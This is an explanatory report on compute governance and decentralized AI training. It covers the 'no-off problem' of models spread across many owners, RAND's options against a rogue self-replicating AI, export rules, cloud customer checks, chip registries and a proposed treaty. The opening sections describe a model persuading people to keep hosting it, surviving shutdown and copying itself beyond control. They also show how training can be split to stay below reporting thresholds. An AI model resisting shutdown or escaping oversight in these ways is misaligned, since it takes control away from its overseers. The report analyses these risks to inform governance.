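Alexander Long, of the start-up Pluralis, named the most worrying version of this possibility in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*. He proposes "protocol learning", in which many people train a model together and receive part-ownership of it in return for their computing power. The model stays divided among their machines, and its users pay the owners for access.

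Long thinks that payment could attract far more computing power than any company has. In 2022 Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts on average, some 70 times the draw of the 350,000 H100 GPUs that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. That comparison is already dated, because New Carlisle alone now has four times as much power as those GPUs would need. Bitcoin's specialised machines also cannot train AI models, so their power use indicates how much people will invest for a reward rather than how much computing power is available to borrow.

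Long argues that if such a network did train a leading model, a small number of people could no longer turn it off. The model would keep working as long as enough machines to hold it stayed online. To shut it down if it turned out to be dangerous, participants would have to give up their income and withdraw at about the same time, and newcomers would have to turn down the chance to replace them. A model able to influence people could also persuade more of them to join. Bitcoin's recovery in 2021 gives some support to the financial part of this argument.

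Outsiders might still be able to stop a model's training by sabotaging it. In one design, contributors put down a deposit, and the network checks a sample of their work and confiscates the deposit if it finds an error. A government could ruin the training run by joining repeatedly, submitting harmful updates and accepting the loss of its deposits. Long points out that this would fail if the network could check all work almost perfectly and with little effort. The only option left might then be to physically disrupt the network's communications. Better protection against sabotage therefore also makes the network harder to shut down. Sabotaging training also wouldn't stop a model that had already been trained.

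Long calls the no-off problem the most significant long-term risk of his approach, but he believes that protocol learning would still make AI safer overall, for these reasons:

- It would spread power. Companies now race because each fears that a rival will get ahead, whereas people who pool their machines could build a better model together than any of them could alone. Small countries could become part-owners instead of customers.
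- It would be open. Everyone could see the training data and methods, so nobody could secretly train a model to misbehave in particular situations.
- It would prevent anyone from taking the model away and removing its safeguards, because no participant would ever hold all the parameters. Changes would need the agreement of many owners.

Long's employer is building this technology, and each of his reasons has a weakness. Nothing would prevent multiple protocols, so rival networks could race one another and the companies. People with more computing power would also have more influence, as Long concedes. Open training data would help investigators, but his claim that openness removes the whole category of hidden dangerous behaviour goes too far. Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will do from its training text, and a contributor can submit a harmful update even when the training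 recipe is public.

The need for agreement among owners could block a malicious change, but it could also delay an urgent shutdown, which would depend on the votes of people who profit from the model. Keeping the parameters divided might also prevent independent safety researchers from examining the model as a whole.

Dividing the model has one advantage for shutdown that Long does not discuss. If nobody has a complete copy, losing any one part disables the whole model. Pluralis-8B had seven stages, and about 60 contributors handled five of them, with roughly 12 machines per stage. If all the machines in one of those stages left together and nobody had saved a copy of its parameters, the model would be lost, even with the other 48 contributors still online. An authority would need to find and remove the right 12 machines before they could pass their parameters to others. That would still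 be difficult, but much easier than persuading everyone to leave.

No existing training run has a no-off problem. Pluralis could have ended Pluralis-8B by switching off its own machines, and Covenant-72B could not have continued without its validator and cloud storage. Long's warning is about networks that developers want to build. If a run continued after its founders tried to stop it, that would be one sign that the developers had succeeded.

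### Last-resort options

Researchers now test whether AI models can copy themselves to other machines without human help, because a model that could do so might restart itself after a shutdown. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American policy research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers how governments might respond if an AI outside human control were spreading around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He looks at three measures that could have global reach and that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

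The most violent way to shut down a pool of machines is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 of them, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the machines might survive, because a windowless building with metal walls cuts the strength of the pulse tenfold and data centres may be at least as well protected. The pulses could also cripple the electricity grids that people depend on, and other nuclear powers might take the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

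Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, though still extremely harmful to hospitals, banks and everyone else who relies on it. Vermeer examines three ways to do it.

| Target | What it would take | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, by which networks tell one another which addresses they can reach | Control of nearly all the large companies that run the internet's backbone, most of them probably outside the United States | A capable AI might set up other routes through smaller or private networks |
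| The Domain Name System | Control of the 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers, nine of them based in the United States | Other servers keep copies that last about a day, and programs can use numerical addresses without names |
| Physical connections | Disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables | Private cables and satellite links would remain |

Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But slowing the AI's communications would only contain it. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and coordinate that work without the internet. Cutting the links between continents could also repeat what happened to the Xerox worm. A pool that trained with long gaps between merges might split into two, and each could carry on alone if it had a working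 coordinator.

The third measure is to fight the AI with other software. One type, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself widely and use up the computing power the AI needs. Another would find and delete the AI's copies. The basic idea is about half a century old. Shoch and Hupp describe Creeper, a program that moved from one ARPANET computer to another, and the Reaper, which followed Creeper around the network and logged out any copies it found.

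A modern hunter program would face a more dangerous opponent and would need to be good at breaking into computers and able to act quickly on its own. A program with those abilities might itself escape control. Vermeer would ideally give digital vermin a kill switch, but he considers it optional because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. He thinks software is more likely to work than the other two measures, but calls it highly speculative.

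Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, so prevention matters most, and governments should plan joint action before a crisis. His paper is a preliminary study of an extreme case. It assumes an AI that can survive without human maintenance, which no existing system can do, and it leaves out cutting power to data centres because that works only locally. Local action would be the obvious choice against today's largest training runs, which take place at a few known sites. The Gameover Zeus operation supports his advice to plan ahead when the machines are in many countries. Investigators had seized the command servers three weeks before the takeover, and had court orders and foreign partners ready when it began.

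## Rules that track and limit large pools of AI chips

A large pool of AI chips is easiest to control before it is built. The builder has to buy tens of thousands of specialised chips, find a site and get a grid connection, and a government can set requirements for any of these steps. The United States has tried export controls and reporting rules, though several of them lasted less than two years. Researchers have proposed chip registries and an international treaty.

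### Why chips are easier to regulate than software

In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed. Sastry and colleagues use this case to show how hard it is to control an algorithm, which anyone can copy once it is public. They argue that computing power is easier to govern because of four properties, though only some of these hold when the chips are scattered.

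Large pools of AI chips can be detected when the chips are in one place. Amazon has announced a supercomputer with 20,000 H100 chips, which needs more than 25 megawatts. The data centres that hold such machines can cover several football fields and are usually easy to spot in satellite images. If the same 20,000 chips were spread across 2,500 buildings, the eight chips in each would draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as a few electric heaters. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that training across many data centres might undermine detection, and that an owner could also hide a single site underground.

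Chips are excludable, which means that whoever holds them can keep other people from using them. A million people can use copies of the same file, but two people cannot use the same chip's full capacity at once. The holder can always disconnect users, however far away they are. The number of holders matters, because a government can order Amazon to cut off a customer far more easily than it can order a thousand hobbyists to do so.

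Computing power can be measured, because an inspector can count the chips and look up their rated speed. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with researchers' skill, which has no good measure. The count is just as valid when the chips are scattered, provided the inspector can find them all.

The fourth property is that very few companies make the chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract-manufacturing market for the most advanced chips, and it relied on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. This concentration gives governments some control over new chips, wherever buyers intend to put them, but none over chips already sold. As pools spread out, detectability is the first property regulators lose, so they have to rely more on the supply chain.

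These properties help regulate training much more than use, because running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, by Sastry and colleagues' estimate. Most of the rules therefore apply to training runs or to clusters big enough for them.

### Thresholds on training

A compute threshold can apply to a model, based on how much computation was used to train it, or to a cluster, based on how fast it could run. The two main laws in force, summarised in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), set thresholds for models. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to evaluate them for safety, including through red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ FLOP. It requires developers to be open about their safety practices and report incidents,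 forbids false statements about catastrophic risks, and sets penalties of up to $1 million.

California's threshold is ten times the European one, so a model can exceed the European threshold but not California's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, which is between the two. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, is also between them, and DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10²⁴, is below both.

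A threshold on training compute applies wherever the chips are, so splitting a training run across ten sites doesn't exempt the developer. But enforcing the threshold requires knowing the total compute used across all sites, and usually only the developer has that figure.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, raises a more basic objection in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, arguing that any fixed threshold will soon be wrong. Computing power gets cheaper every year, so the threshold gradually covers start-ups that lawmakers never meant to burden. If lawmakers raise it to spare them, they miss smaller models that have caught up with the large models of a few years before. Ball gives the example of GPT-4, which he describes as having 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months after its release, models with eight billion parameters matched the original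 GPT-4 on some important tests.

California had tried to address the first half of this problem in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Later versions of the bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million. As computing prices fell, a developer would have needed more computation to reach $100 million. This would have protected small companies but made the other half of the problem worse.

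Ball accepts that a threshold is a reasonable way to identify the few companies a government should talk to in the next year or two. His argument is stronger against laws meant to last.

### Thresholds on clusters

A cluster threshold has the advantage that regulators can learn about a machine before anyone trains a model on it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, contained both kinds of threshold. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large clusters had to report where they were and how much computing power they had. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), a cluster counted as large if it met three conditions:

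1. The machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
2. Links of over 100 billion bits per second connected them, directly or through other machines in the group.
3. Together they could in theory do 10²⁰ operations per second.

At full speed, a cluster of exactly that size would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At the 41% of the theoretical maximum that Meta achieved with Llama, it would take about 28 days. A cluster a third as large could reach the training threshold in under three months at the same 41%, and its owner would then have had to report the model even though the cluster was too small to be reported.

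The number of chips needed to reach 10²⁰ operations per second depends on which measure of a chip's speed is used, and the order did not specify one. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the threshold would be about 100,000 chips. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would lower the threshold to about 50,000. Manufacturers also advertise a speed with "sparsity", in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its calculations, and this doubles the speed again.

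The following September the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed permanent rules in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposal specified that computing speed would be counted without sparsity, and it made two larger changes to the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum link speed from 100 to 300 billion bits per second, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted, and it dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre.

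The draft's higher speed threshold narrowed the rule. A cluster with links like those of Germany's JUPITER, at 200 billion bits per second, would have met the order's networking threshold but not the draft's, at least if each link counts separately. The links Meta used for Llama, at 400 billion, would have met both.

Dropping the location requirement widened the rule. Suppose a company had two halls in neighbouring cities, each with 60,000 H100s, and joined them with very fast fibre. Neither hall alone would have reached 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second, so the order would not have required a report. Under the draft, the halls could have counted as one cluster. But the draft still referred to "data center networking", and the company's lawyers might have argued that a cable between cities did not qualify. Neither text would have covered the links of two to five billion bits per second that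 Google used to train a model across four regions.

Under the draft, companies would have had to tell the Bureau every quarter about any large training runs or clusters planned for the next six months. The Bureau would have sent them questions, including some about safety tests and protection against theft, and they would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

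Complying would have taken little time. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the total burden would be 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, less than a fifth of one employee's working year.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Bureau had finalized its draft. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the order as "now defunct".

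| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Training | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | Training | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data | Revoked January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second, links over 100 billion bits per second, one data centre | Revoked January 2025 |
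| Draft reporting rule | Clusters | Over 10²⁰ operations per second, links over 300 billion bits per second | Never in force |

Clusters have outgrown the order's thresholds. At the per-chip speed Meta achieved, a site with a million H100-equivalents, like the largest of 2026, could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁵ in seven hours.

### The export rule that counted bandwidth

The United States has also tried to limit how well chips work together. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The processing score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes.

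Nvidia's A100 was just over the first limit and exactly at the second. It did 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and its links carried 600 gigabytes per second. The limit on link speed made sense for a rule about pools, since developers train leading models on many chips at once. A fast chip with slow links is less useful in a group, especially for tensor parallelism, which needs the fastest links.

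Nvidia responded by slowing the links without changing the processors. The A800, a version of the A100 for China, carried 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 also carried 400, compared with 900 for the H100. Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 to China without a licence.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s without tensor parallelism. It divided the model by layer and by expert instead, which needs less traffic between neighbouring chips. The H800's slower links evidently did not stop a skilled team from training a strong model, but they might have mattered more in a larger run. DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth as much computation to train as Llama 3.1 405B.

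In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the bandwidth condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. It also added limits on the score per unit of chip area, to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many smaller chips. These changes brought the A800 and H800 under the export controls.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's processing speed but worked very well in groups because it kept the full 900 gigabytes per second of bandwidth between chips. It also had 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so a server with eight H20s could hold all of DeepSeek-V3, unlike one with eight H100s. For each version of the rule, Nvidia designed a chip around a useful property that the rule left uncontrolled.

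American policy on these sales has since changed direction more than once. The government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and relented that summer. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers.

The AI Diffusion Rule, a broader export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, never took effect. It would have capped national pools of computing power by limiting the total that most countries could import to roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027, with exceptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced the withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* reports that the government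 promised to replace the rule later.

### Checks on cloud customers

Export controls do little to restrict developers who rent chips instead of buying them. Most AI development uses rented chips, and in 2024 Sastry and colleagues found that three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, ran most of the suitable data centres outside China. They suggest a "know your customer" rule, like those for banks, that would require cloud providers to identify their large customers and report heavy use. A provider that knows its customers can also cut one off quickly in an emergency. Sastry and colleagues compare this with the way hosting companies can take illegal websites offline even though the owners are often anonymous.

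Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to propose two rules on the use of American cloud services. The first would have required American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department chose its own test, a model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster that met the order's definition. The second would have required foreign resellers of these services to verify their customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment and login IP addresses.

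The reporting rule applied only to runs that met both conditions, so a customer who split a run between two providers might not have triggered either provider's duty to report. The rule did not cover American customers.

Ball expected the Commerce Department to turn its draft into a binding rule, probably with a compute threshold. He warned that any threshold would give people who wanted to avoid the checks "precise instructions for how to do so", since they could split a run into three or four parts and stay below the limit at each facility. SB 1047 would have had the same weakness, because it required checks only when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the law. The governor vetoed that bill, and the federal draft was still unfinished when Trump revoked the order behind it.

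### Chip registries and location checks

A regulator who wanted to find a split run could start by tracking the chips. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry of AI chips. In a simple version, every advanced chip would enter the registry when it left the factory, and each seller would record the new owner. This is practical for new chips because almost all of them pass through a few companies.

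Older chips are harder to register, and even a small unregistered share is a lot of computing power. If a registry covered 98% of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that existed in late 2025, the remaining 314,000 would be enough for 19 clusters the size of the one that trained Llama 3.1 405B.

A registry also depends on honest entries, and a smuggler can report that a chip is still in a warehouse in Singapore when it is in Shenzhen. Location verification is meant to expose such false reports. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply took. At the speed of light in fibre, a signal can travel at most 500 kilometres and back in five milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is no farther away than that. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there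 over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds.

The owner can delay an answer but cannot make it arrive early, so a fast answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow answer proves little, because ordinary network congestion could have caused it. The method also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, because if someone extracts the key, another machine can answer in the chip's place.

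In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification in advanced chips sold abroad. A chip registry has had less legislative support and remains mainly a proposal in policy papers. An inspector could use either tool to locate chips, but not to see what they are computing.

### Limits on which chips may be linked

Sastry and colleagues also mention capping the size of a pool by physically limiting networking between chips. A manufacturer could, for example, build chips that exchange data at full speed with a fixed group of other chips and only slowly with anything outside it. Buyers could run ordinary programs on such a group but would find it hard to join many groups into a large training cluster.

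Such a limit could slow training substantially. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model with 128 GPUs sharing each copy, each step took 1.1 seconds of arithmetic and about 0.09 seconds of merging. If the chips allowed only one gigabyte per second outside the group of 128, instead of 50, merging would take about 4.4 seconds, and the GPUs would spend most of their time waiting. A developer could reduce the delay by merging less often, so the limit would work best against conventional training.

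The right group size is hard to choose. A limit of eight H100s would be too small for some models that are already public, such as DeepSeek-V3, while a limit of 128 would allow quite large training runs. The closest the United States came to such a policy was the October 2022 export rule, which slowed all of a chip's links instead of restricting which chips it could connect to. Sastry and colleagues present their version as an idea to explore, and they disagree about which of their proposals would be desirable.

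### A treaty to register small clusters

The most restrictive plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop anyone from building AI that is much more capable than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead the treaty and try to bring in every other country.

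The treaty would set limits on both training and clusters:

- New training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would monitor them.
- Smaller runs would be free of restrictions.
- Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to register them and keep them in a monitored facility.

The ban would apply well below the scale of today's leading models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the maximum computation. Covenant-72B, INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B, which developers trained on contributed machines, would all have needed approval. People could keep using existing models.

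Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider it much worse to set the limit too high than too low. They also expect that better methods will make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP more productive by the time any treaty takes effect.

The limit of 16 chips is about 6,300 times lower than the threshold for clusters in Executive Order 14110. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can do 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. They would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed, and about five at the speed Meta achieved. A single group below the limit would therefore find it very hard to carry out a banned run unnoticed.

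Sixteen H100s could easily carry out a run that needed approval, though, reaching 10²² FLOP in about a week at full speed, or 18 days at Meta's speed. The registration rule therefore protects the upper threshold much better than the lower one. Both calculations assume that groups of 16 chips do not work together.

To enforce the limit, governments would first have to find existing chips. Scher and colleagues propose doing this with sales records, compulsory reporting, power readings, intelligence work and surprise inspections. They think it would be inadequate to register only new chips and let the old ones become obsolete, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also don't trust remote checks, because an owner could refuse to install the necessary software, so they would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first.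 Their methods overlap with the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe.

The treaty would also restrict research. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. If that continued, 16 chips could do three years from now what takes 432 today, and the limit would have to fall to less than one chip to give the same protection. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues reject. They would prefer to ban research that makes training more efficient. They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, few enough for governments to check through interviews and whistleblowers.

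The treaty has no legal force. Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist, and they suggest that governments start by exchanging information and build up from there. If a country broke the rules, or stayed outside the treaty and pursued the banned technology, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its work in other ways.

### Cost, privacy and concentration of power

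The burden of these rules depends mostly on where the threshold is. The draft reporting rule would have affected 15 companies at most, all of them large. The treaty would affect many universities, which Ball says have a few hundred GPUs each at best. A laboratory with 20 H100s would have to move them into a monitored facility, even if it used them only to study proteins. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small amounts of computing power from regulation, and a limit of 16 chips seems hard to reconcile with that advice.

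The treaty's largest drawback would be the loss of AI systems that nobody could build while it lasted, possibly for decades. It would also hurt chip companies and their investors, and the United States would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks, but reply that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that governments do not tolerate risks anywhere near that high from other technologies, such as nuclear power. This argument is persuasive for anyone who accepts the 10% figure. But the figure is based on opinion rather than measurement, and a reader who puts the risk at one in ten thousand would weigh the drawbacks very differently.

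Even mild rules create privacy risks. A cloud provider that keeps every customer's payment details and login addresses has a record that thieves and governments might want. Reports about clusters can reveal business plans, and a complete registry would show each country how much computing power its rivals have. The Bureau of Industry and Security promised to keep companies' answers confidential under the Defense Production Act, the law on which it based its draft. The treaty would create greater risks because it would give inspectors lasting access to other countries' most advanced machines.

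Sastry and colleagues also warn that compute governance could concentrate power, because whoever decides which clusters may operate decides who can develop AI. They suggest legal safeguards, regular reviews and limiting such controls to risks that regulators cannot deal with after the fact. Under the treaty, the decisions would be made by an Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues say that a small council could change the rules quickly. However, every other country would be subject to rules that it could not amend.

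Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the treaty to track researchers and control computing power, but argue that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that followed its orders, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. That danger is serious, but it would arise only if someone worked out how to make such a system obedient, and the rest of their case for the treaty depends on the view that developers are not on course to do so.

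Ball objects that strict rules could backfire. He compares an attempt to control AI development with the "War on Drugs" and expects it would drive much of the work into secrecy, leaving governments with less control than before. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would give some companies a strong reason to hide their work, whereas the reporting rules gave them little reason to, because reporting was a small burden and did not stop them from doing anything.

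## Does spreading the machines out defeat these rules?

All of these rules depend on a government being able to find either the machines or the people who run them. Some critics think that spreading the machines out will make this impossible. Put as a series of steps, their argument is:

1. Developers can train capable models on machines in many different places.
2. Those machines can escape notice.
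3. No single party can halt them.
4. Therefore, rules built around large, visible clusters will fail.

The conclusion needs only the first premise and one of the other two, but both must be true of the same pool. Rules would fail against a pool that nobody can find, or one that is visible but that nobody can stop. A company that trains a leading model across ten campuses doesn't defeat the rules if a regulator can see the campuses and give the company orders.

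### How the debate developed

The worry is older than most of the technology. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) borrowed the term "structuring" from finance, where it means breaking up large payments so that no bank has to report them, as money launderers do. Compute structuring breaks up a training run in the same way. Egan and Heim suggested having cloud providers share information about their customers and governments make spot checks, which seemed manageable because few customers wanted that much computing power.

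Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional in 2024, gave a reason besides falling prices to expect compute thresholds to fail even without dispersed training. OpenAI's new o1 models improved their answers by computing for longer after a user asked a question, and a threshold on training compute does not count that extra computation. He thought o1 would probably have fallen outside California's SB 1047, a bill meant to cover the next generation of leading models.

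Ball was less sure about dispersal. He wrote that nobody knew whether a training run could cross data centres with different owners or mix different kinds of chip, and he thought a network of personal devices like Folding@home was unlikely. Developers have since done all three on a small scale. Ball still expected progress, because almost everyone in AI research stood to gain from it, including large companies short of electricity, universities short of chips and Chinese developers subject to American export controls.

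In 2025 Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported a calmer view from two compute governance researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. They said that only about a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity to train a leading model, even across several sites, and that a government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips ended up. Anyone else would need sites too big to hide and large construction projects to lay fibre between them.

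Later training runs have weakened the point about fibre. Google has trained a model across four regions over the kind of links that already exist between data centres, and Covenant-72B's contributors used the internet. The point about ownership has held up better, because the number of chips needed has kept growing.

Later in 2025 Kryś and colleagues named three dangers. First, compute structuring becomes easier when the parts of a run rarely need to communicate. Second, advanced abilities could spread to more people, especially if the companies that now publish their models stop doing so and contributors train replacements together. Third, governments could lose the ability to shut a model down. Someone who has downloaded a large model now needs a cluster to run it for many users, and a government can act against that cluster. A true peer-to-peer network would have no central cluster to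 act against.

Kryś and colleagues still expected export controls to be useful. Training with less communication changes where the chips can be but does not reduce the number needed, and large companies can adopt any method that start-ups invent. They suggested extending the controls to the speed of a chip's memory and to the networking inside a server.

In 2026 Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a simulator from published experiments and found that rules counting only processing rate leave a gap, though exploiting it gets steeply more expensive as models get larger. The gap affects the treaty his colleagues proposed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the treaty already forbade unregistered machines from working together above its limit, but that inspectors who found one small group of chips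 might not be able to prove it belonged to a larger pool.

### Can dispersed machines train capable models?

A company with large sites and its own fibre almost certainly can. The largest published run on machines joined by the ordinary internet is still Covenant-72B, which used about a thousandth of the computation of Grok 4.

Scattered machines also use computation less efficiently, partly because machines with little memory can only hold models too small to make good use of a long training run. Rahman estimates that a dispersed run within the treaty's limits on cluster size could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, but produce a model no better than an ordinary run would with about a fifth of the computation.

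Supporters of the premise can reply that this estimate covers only pretraining, the first and longest phase and the hardest to disperse. Reinforcement learning needs much less communication, and Transformer gave its growing importance as the main reason Heim and Pilz's reassurance might not last. In the same article, the researcher Ege Erdil warned that nobody understood the new methods well enough to be sure.

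People who agree on these facts can still disagree about the risk. If a model is dangerous only when it is more capable than the models defenders have, a network that stays years behind the leaders is not much of a threat. Kryś and colleagues lean towards this view, saying governments may not need to intervene if contributed training lags far enough behind and defences improve. But if some fixed level of skill is dangerous, for example at designing weapons, the lag only delays the problem.

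### Can they escape notice?

The best case against this premise concerns rented chips. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that cloud providers combine records that most of them already keep:

1. Each provider checks its customers' identities and records how much computation each job uses, how fast it runs and how much data its machines exchange.
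2. It marks any job that might be training. The marking starts well below the legal threshold, at perhaps 10²⁴ operations for a threshold of 10²⁶, because a large run may consist of many smaller jobs.
3. The providers, or a regulator, add up each customer's marked jobs. They combine jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time if these exchanged more than a set amount of data.
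4. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model within a few years, an inspector takes a closer look.

Suppose a customer runs a job of 3 × 10²⁵ operations with each of five providers. No single job reaches 10²⁶, but together they total 1.5 × 10²⁶, which triggers a visit to the customer. A customer could try to disguise training as another kind of work, but Seferis and Fist point out that this can only add activity, not remove the computation that training needs. They accept some false alarms because few customers are large enough to cause them.

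Larger training runs also help the regulator. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that a single provider can easily see a run spread across its own data centres, and that splitting a run among providers takes more of them as models grow. If each provider's share had to stay below 10²⁶ operations, a run of 10²⁷ would need more than ten providers. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten could host a leading model's training. This would be much of an obstacle only if smaller companies also had to report.

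The method's one acknowledged weakness is training that exchanges almost no data. Seferis and Fist thought such training unlikely to work for leading models, partly because the experiments they cite used only four servers. The Covenant-72B run was far larger, but its traffic was still heavy, with each participant downloading up to 20 updates of about two gigabytes each in every round of roughly 21 minutes. A cloud provider looking for such transfers would have had little trouble finding them.

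Rahman is much more pessimistic about monitoring traffic, but he considers a different case, in which the developer owns the chips. No cloud provider has records of the jobs, and only internet companies could see the data. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so they could see only its volume and destination. He calculates that a large run could need less bandwidth per site than an average American home connection provides. He rates this kind of monitoring "very low" in effectiveness, though he allows that more research might find a method that works.

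The two papers are therefore compatible. Hiding a large run on rented chips looks difficult if providers cooperate, but traffic alone is unlikely to reveal one on privately owned chips. That detection is feasible does not mean anyone is doing it. Seferis and Fist say that the reporting between providers exists only in part and that the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to coordinate.

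### Can nobody halt them?

No published run has met this condition. Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B relied on its validator and on a storage service from one company, Cloudflare, through which all participants exchanged their updates. A court order to Cloudflare would at least have interrupted the run.

The network that paid the participants may have had a controller too. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI left Bittensor in April, a month after announcing its model. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control of the network and suspending payments to Covenant AI's projects. Steeves responded on social media without addressing the accusations, which remain one side's account of a business dispute. But the article also says that three people jointly managed the network's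 upgrades, so the network did have people in charge.

The reply is that these are features of early systems, which developers are trying to remove. Steeves predicted that the dispute would lead to the first projects on Bittensor that run "headless", without an owner. If he is right, the no-off problem will exist in practice, though such projects would still need some way to reject bad updates and pay their contributors.

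### Rahman's countermeasures

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a more sweeping sceptical argument by Mueller that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would take total control of all networked computers, which is unrealistic at best. The paper also warns that if dispersed training keeps growing, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect leading training runs physically.

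However, governments do not have to watch every computer if they can follow the specialised chips, the money and the people. Rahman rates how well six measures would work if governments adopted them.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
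| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These ratings are his judgements, not outputs of the simulator. He rejects bandwidth limits despite the "high" in the first row because enforcing them would require governments to slow ordinary households' internet connections.

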